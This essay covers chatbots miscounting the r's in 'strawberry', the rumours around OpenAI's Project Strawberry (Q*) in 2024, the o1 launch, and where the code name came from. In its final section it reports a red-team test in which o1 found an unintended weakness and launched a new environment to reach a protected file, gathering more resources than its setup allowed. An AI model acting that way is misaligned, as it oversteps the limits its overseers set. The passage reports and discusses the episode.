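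The experiments count against the strongest version of the first view. If GPT-4o had no information about letters, a few thousand examples about r's couldn't have made it so much better at counting m's. The second view doesn't explain everything either. Copilot had all ten letters in front of it and still gave arguments for the wrong answer, and the small models miscounted apples that were whole tokens. The arguments that follow the wrong answer are better evidence for the critics than the wrong answer itself, because in them a chatbot states the facts correctly and then draws a conclusion that contradicts them.

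A wrong answer is a good reason not to trust a chatbot's count, or its confidence, unless the chatbot has run code. It is weak evidence about how well the model handles problems that don't depend on individual letters. A right answer to the original question now shows very little, because the model may simply have learned that the answer is three.

A better test would use many unfamiliar words, avoid the shortcuts that Acharya and colleagues found, and record whether the model was allowed to write out its steps or run code. One invented word isn't enough. A Straight Dope poster asked Copilot about "strawgorfler" and got the right answer, three. The poster then asked about "strawgorrfler" and got the right answer, four, but got three after repeating the question in a new chat.

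## OpenAI's Project Strawberry and the confusion of 2024

In the summer of 2024, people were asking chatbots how many r's are in "strawberry" while rumours spread about an unreleased OpenAI model called Strawberry. The question and the code name became famous within weeks of each other, and many people concluded that OpenAI had named its model after the question. The project began before either became famous, and the public first knew it as Q*.

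### From Q* to Strawberry

Reuters reported on Q* in November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Some people at the company thought Q* could be a breakthrough in the search for AGI, according to a passage VentureBeat later quoted. Other reports connected Q* with Altman's dismissal, according to the newsletter Everyday AI the following summer. No one outside OpenAI yet knew much about what Q* did.

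The name Strawberry became public on 12 July 2024. Reuters had seen a copy of an internal OpenAI document in May, and a person familiar with the project had described the plan it contained. OpenAI wanted Strawberry models to plan far enough ahead to search the web on their own and do what the company called "deep research". The company was training and testing them on a special dataset for this, and also planned to try them on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

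The document described Strawberry's purpose but not how it worked, which Reuters' source said was a tightly kept secret even inside OpenAI. Reuters couldn't determine the document's exact date or how close the project was to release. Its report doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the name. The technology columnist M.G. Siegler, in *'Strawberry' Fields of Research*, called it "a decidedly better codename for Q*".

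One source told Reuters that the method was similar to STaR, or Self-Taught Reasoner, a Stanford technique from 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trains on the attempts that came out right. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that such a method could in theory take language models beyond human intelligence, which he found "both exciting and terrifying". He wasn't commenting on Strawberry itself, since he had no connection with OpenAI and wasn't familiar with the project.

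### The rumours of August 2024

On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in planters, with the caption "i love summer in the garden". VentureBeat collected reactions, including one from an account specializing in AI rumours that asked what other clues anyone needed. Another was from Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus AI and took the picture as a reference to Project Strawberry. An unidentified model called "anonymous-chatbot" had also appeared on a public site for comparing chatbots. Early users thought it reasoned better than GPT-4o, but it turned out to be an update of GPT-4o.

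Minutes after the photograph, an anonymous account called @iruletheworldmo told its followers that they were about to "taste agi" and that "altman's strawberry is the key". Herrman (2024) opens *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad*, a column for New York magazine, with these posts and concedes that they would sound like nonsense to most people. The account's profile picture showed the main character of *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an AI.

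The account also welcomed its readers to "level two", which many took to mean AI that could reason as well as chat. On 8 August Altman replied, "amazing tbh". Although the reply contained no information, it persuaded people that the account might have inside knowledge. *GPT-4o Large?* (Eliaçık, 2024) suggested that @iruletheworldmo was either very clever marketing or an early AGI. Marie Haynes, who wrote about her part in the affair, thought it would be irresponsible of Altman to encourage a troll, and so began to wonder whether the account was genuine. She refreshed her feed every few minutes and ran the account's strawberry pictures through a tool that looks for hidden messages.

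On 12 August, @iruletheworldmo announced something for ten o'clock the next morning, but all that came was a version of GPT-4o that had already been running in ChatGPT for a week. The account had also promised GPT-5 for 15 August, about a year before its actual release. The Reddit forum r/singularity eventually banned any mention of the account. *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, the online version of Herrman's column, concludes that the person behind it "didn't know anything".

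On 15 August, the day GPT-5 was expected but not released, a woman calling herself Lily Ashwood joined a live voice discussion on X. Some participants decided that she was GPT-5 and started testing her with chatbot-style requests. When they asked for three ways to reduce a carbon footprint, she included getting up and joining a protest. Asked whether an AI should decide who gets a job, she said no, because her algorithms weren't refined enough.

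Listeners found more evidence in the sound of her voice and in her name, which contains the letters I-L-Y-A. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had recently left the company. Ashwood described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts and released a video mocking the episode, which some viewers took as further proof that she was an AI. Haynes believed in her at first but added a note on 17 August calling the whole thing "a grift". The newsletter GenAI360's *🍓, Multimodal Llamas, the New GPT-4 Model* still said that both accounts "may or may not be real".

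Better information came in late August from the technology news site The Information. Two people who had worked on Strawberry told its reporters that the model could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before, and that researchers hoped to launch it in a chatbot, possibly ChatGPT, "as soon as this fall". Soto (2024) summarized this reporting in *The Information*, a LessWrong forum post named after the news site. According to the post, the project's main purpose was to produce training data for OpenAI's next large model, Orion, and OpenAI had shown Strawberry to US officials. On 28 August the podcaster Brian McCullough (2024) explained to his listeners why so many people were posting strawberries.

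By then some of the claims in circulation came from insiders and others were guesses:

| Claim in August 2024 | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly Q* | Internal document and people who knew the project | Correct |
| It might reach ChatGPT by the autumn | Two people who had worked on it | Correct |
| Altman's photograph was a hint about it | Subject and timing | Plausible, but Altman doesn't seem to have confirmed it |
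| Strawberry was GPT-5 | Guesswork | Wrong; OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| @iruletheworldmo had inside knowledge | Altman's reply | Its release dates were wrong |
| Lily Ashwood was an AI | Her voice, her manner and the letters of her name | Wrong |

### The release of o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The Verge, quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI Reasons ‘o1’ is a Better Name than ‘Strawberry’*, called o1 "the extremely hyped Strawberry model". The number in the new name stood for "resetting the counter back to 1". Siegler thought OpenAI should have kept the name "Strawberry", partly because customers now had to choose between "o1" and "4o".

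OpenAI had been working towards such a model since at least May 2023, when it published research in which it rewarded a model for each correct step in a mathematics solution, as Fortune (2024) pointed out on launch day. For o1, it used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce long chains of thought. OpenAI reported that o1 became more accurate with more of this training and with more time to think about a question. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly so that it could monitor the full text for signs of manipulation and partly for competitive reasons.

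The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved about a tenth. But the public couldn't use that version of o1 yet, and o1-preview scored about 45%. Developers paid 60 dollars for every million tokens o1-preview produced, four times the price of GPT-4o.

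The release matched only part of the document Reuters had seen. At launch, o1 could reason at length, but it couldn't search the web. OpenAI released a product called deep research in February 2025.

Most people didn't switch to reasoning models straight away. According to Altman's figures from August 2025, which Willison (2025) quoted, the share of free ChatGPT users who used reasoning models each day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. By 2026 long reasoning was a normal part of the leading models.

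### Did the name come from the letter question?

The day after the launch, Willison reposted a statement in which Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, denied that the name Strawberry came from the letter-counting question. "We just chose a random word," Brown wrote, and he called the match a coincidence as far as anyone at OpenAI knew.

Many people found this hard to believe, because OpenAI was using the question itself. In one of the examples it published with o1, the model had to decipher a coded message. The prompt gave one solved example, in which "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" meant "Think step by step". Each pair of letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. For instance, "oy" stands for t, the 20th letter, because o is the 15th and y is the 25th.

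The coded message began "oyekaijzdf", which stands for "there". *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, a long Chinese article on how o1 might work, works through the code to get "THERE ARE THREE RS IN STRAWBERRY". According to SiliconANGLE (2024), o1-preview solved the message in dozens of steps. Rob Schlaff (2024), in *Why Did OpenAI Nickname its Latest Model “Strawberry”?*, noticed that ChatGPT also included the letter-counting question among the prompts it suggested to people trying o1.

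OpenAI's staff clearly knew the joke by September 2024, as did most people who followed AI. OpenAI would have been tempted to make it wherever the name Strawberry had come from, so the example is poor evidence of why the company had chosen that name at least four months earlier.

OpenAI can't have taken the name from the craze of August 2024, because Reuters saw it in a document in May. But people were probably discussing the letter question from around the start of the year. Reuters' sources had also seen demonstrations earlier that year that OpenAI staff still called Q*. If the staff were using the current name, the change to Strawberry came between those demonstrations and May, when some AI researchers already knew the question. There is no public record of the day OpenAI chose the name or of whether whoever chose it had seen the question, so the dates can't settle whether the name came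 from it.

The remaining evidence is the denial from Brown, who worked on the project and had little to gain from it, since a model named after the mistake it corrected would have made a better story. His statement doesn't rule out an accidental link, because someone trying to think of a random word may come up with one they have seen recently. But it is the only direct testimony, and nobody with inside knowledge seems to have contradicted it, so OpenAI probably did not choose the name because of the letter question.

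Writers had been repeating the claim that the code name came from the letter-counting question since before the launch. Dan Shipper's article for Every, *OpenAI’s New Model, Strawberry, Explained*, says the model is called Strawberry, adds "Here's why", and then describes ChatGPT's trouble counting the r's in the word, without citing a source for the connection. DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* suggested only that the project might owe its name to the word. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the reason for the name.

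People kept repeating the story after Brown denied it. About a week after the launch, Schlaff called the name "an inside joke" about the r's. The Chinese article gives a fuller version, in which people noticed that GPT models couldn't count the r's, heard that OpenAI had a new model that could, and began to talk about a model called Strawberry. In December, three months after Brown had called the code name random, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* still described it as intentional.

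Schlaff's post also shows how the belief could spread through chatbots. He asked GPT-4o where the name came from, and it answered that nobody had officially confirmed a link with the letter question. When he told it to look this up, it found an article that mentioned the question and changed its answer. Schlaff remarked that it had taken a while to get to the right answer, but the first one was closer to the truth.

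### Yudkowsky's strawberries and OpenAI's

The duplication task played a much smaller part in the confusion. The clearest example is a comment thread under Soto's post that begins "Did they name it after the strawberry problem!?" Another commenter took "the strawberry problem" to mean the letter-counting question and gave several reasons to doubt that the name came from it. One was that a breakthrough in planning wouldn't obviously help a model count letters, although a chain of thought does help.

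Another of the commenter's reasons was the belief that the first reports of "Strawberry" had appeared in 2023, before the letter question, but the 2023 reports were about Q*. The commenter also suggested that the name might instead have come from Altman growing strawberries at home, or from OpenAI playing on a well-known comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which intelligence is a cake and reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top.

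The person who started the thread then wrote, "I meant this strawberry problem." This was almost certainly the duplication task, since many LessWrong readers know Yudkowsky's work. The other commenter cited Brown's statement and added that nothing in OpenAI's description of o1 suggested "either strawberry problem". The two had been using the same phrase for different problems while discussing a model code-named Strawberry.

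Such examples are rare. Elon Musk's strawberry fields would have been just as natural a guess, but it is hard to find anyone who made that guess in print at the time. Most people posting strawberries in August 2024 had probably never heard of the duplication task, and those who had could usually tell from context that the talk was about a product.

Further down the same page, someone asks whether people should worry about "the alignment of Strawberry itself", meaning whether OpenAI's model might be misaligned and pass its faults on to Orion through the training data. A reader could still confuse this with the older phrase "strawberry alignment".

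Scott Alexander, a writer who has followed Yudkowsky's arguments for years, used the code name throughout *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten on 18 September 2024. He describes a test in which OpenAI asked o1 to break into a protected file. The testers had set up the computer badly, so the file was out of reach. The model found another weakness and used it to create a new test environment with the file inside. OpenAI reported that when the goal proved impossible, the model "gathered more resources" to achieve it.

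Alexander wasn't very alarmed, since the testers had told the model to hack and had made hacking easy. But Yudkowsky's example is about an AI that goes beyond its instructions to finish a harmless job, as this one did. Alexander mentions Yudkowsky in the post but not the two strawberries on a plate. Someone who knew only the thought experiment could read much of his account of "Strawberry" before realizing that it was about a product.
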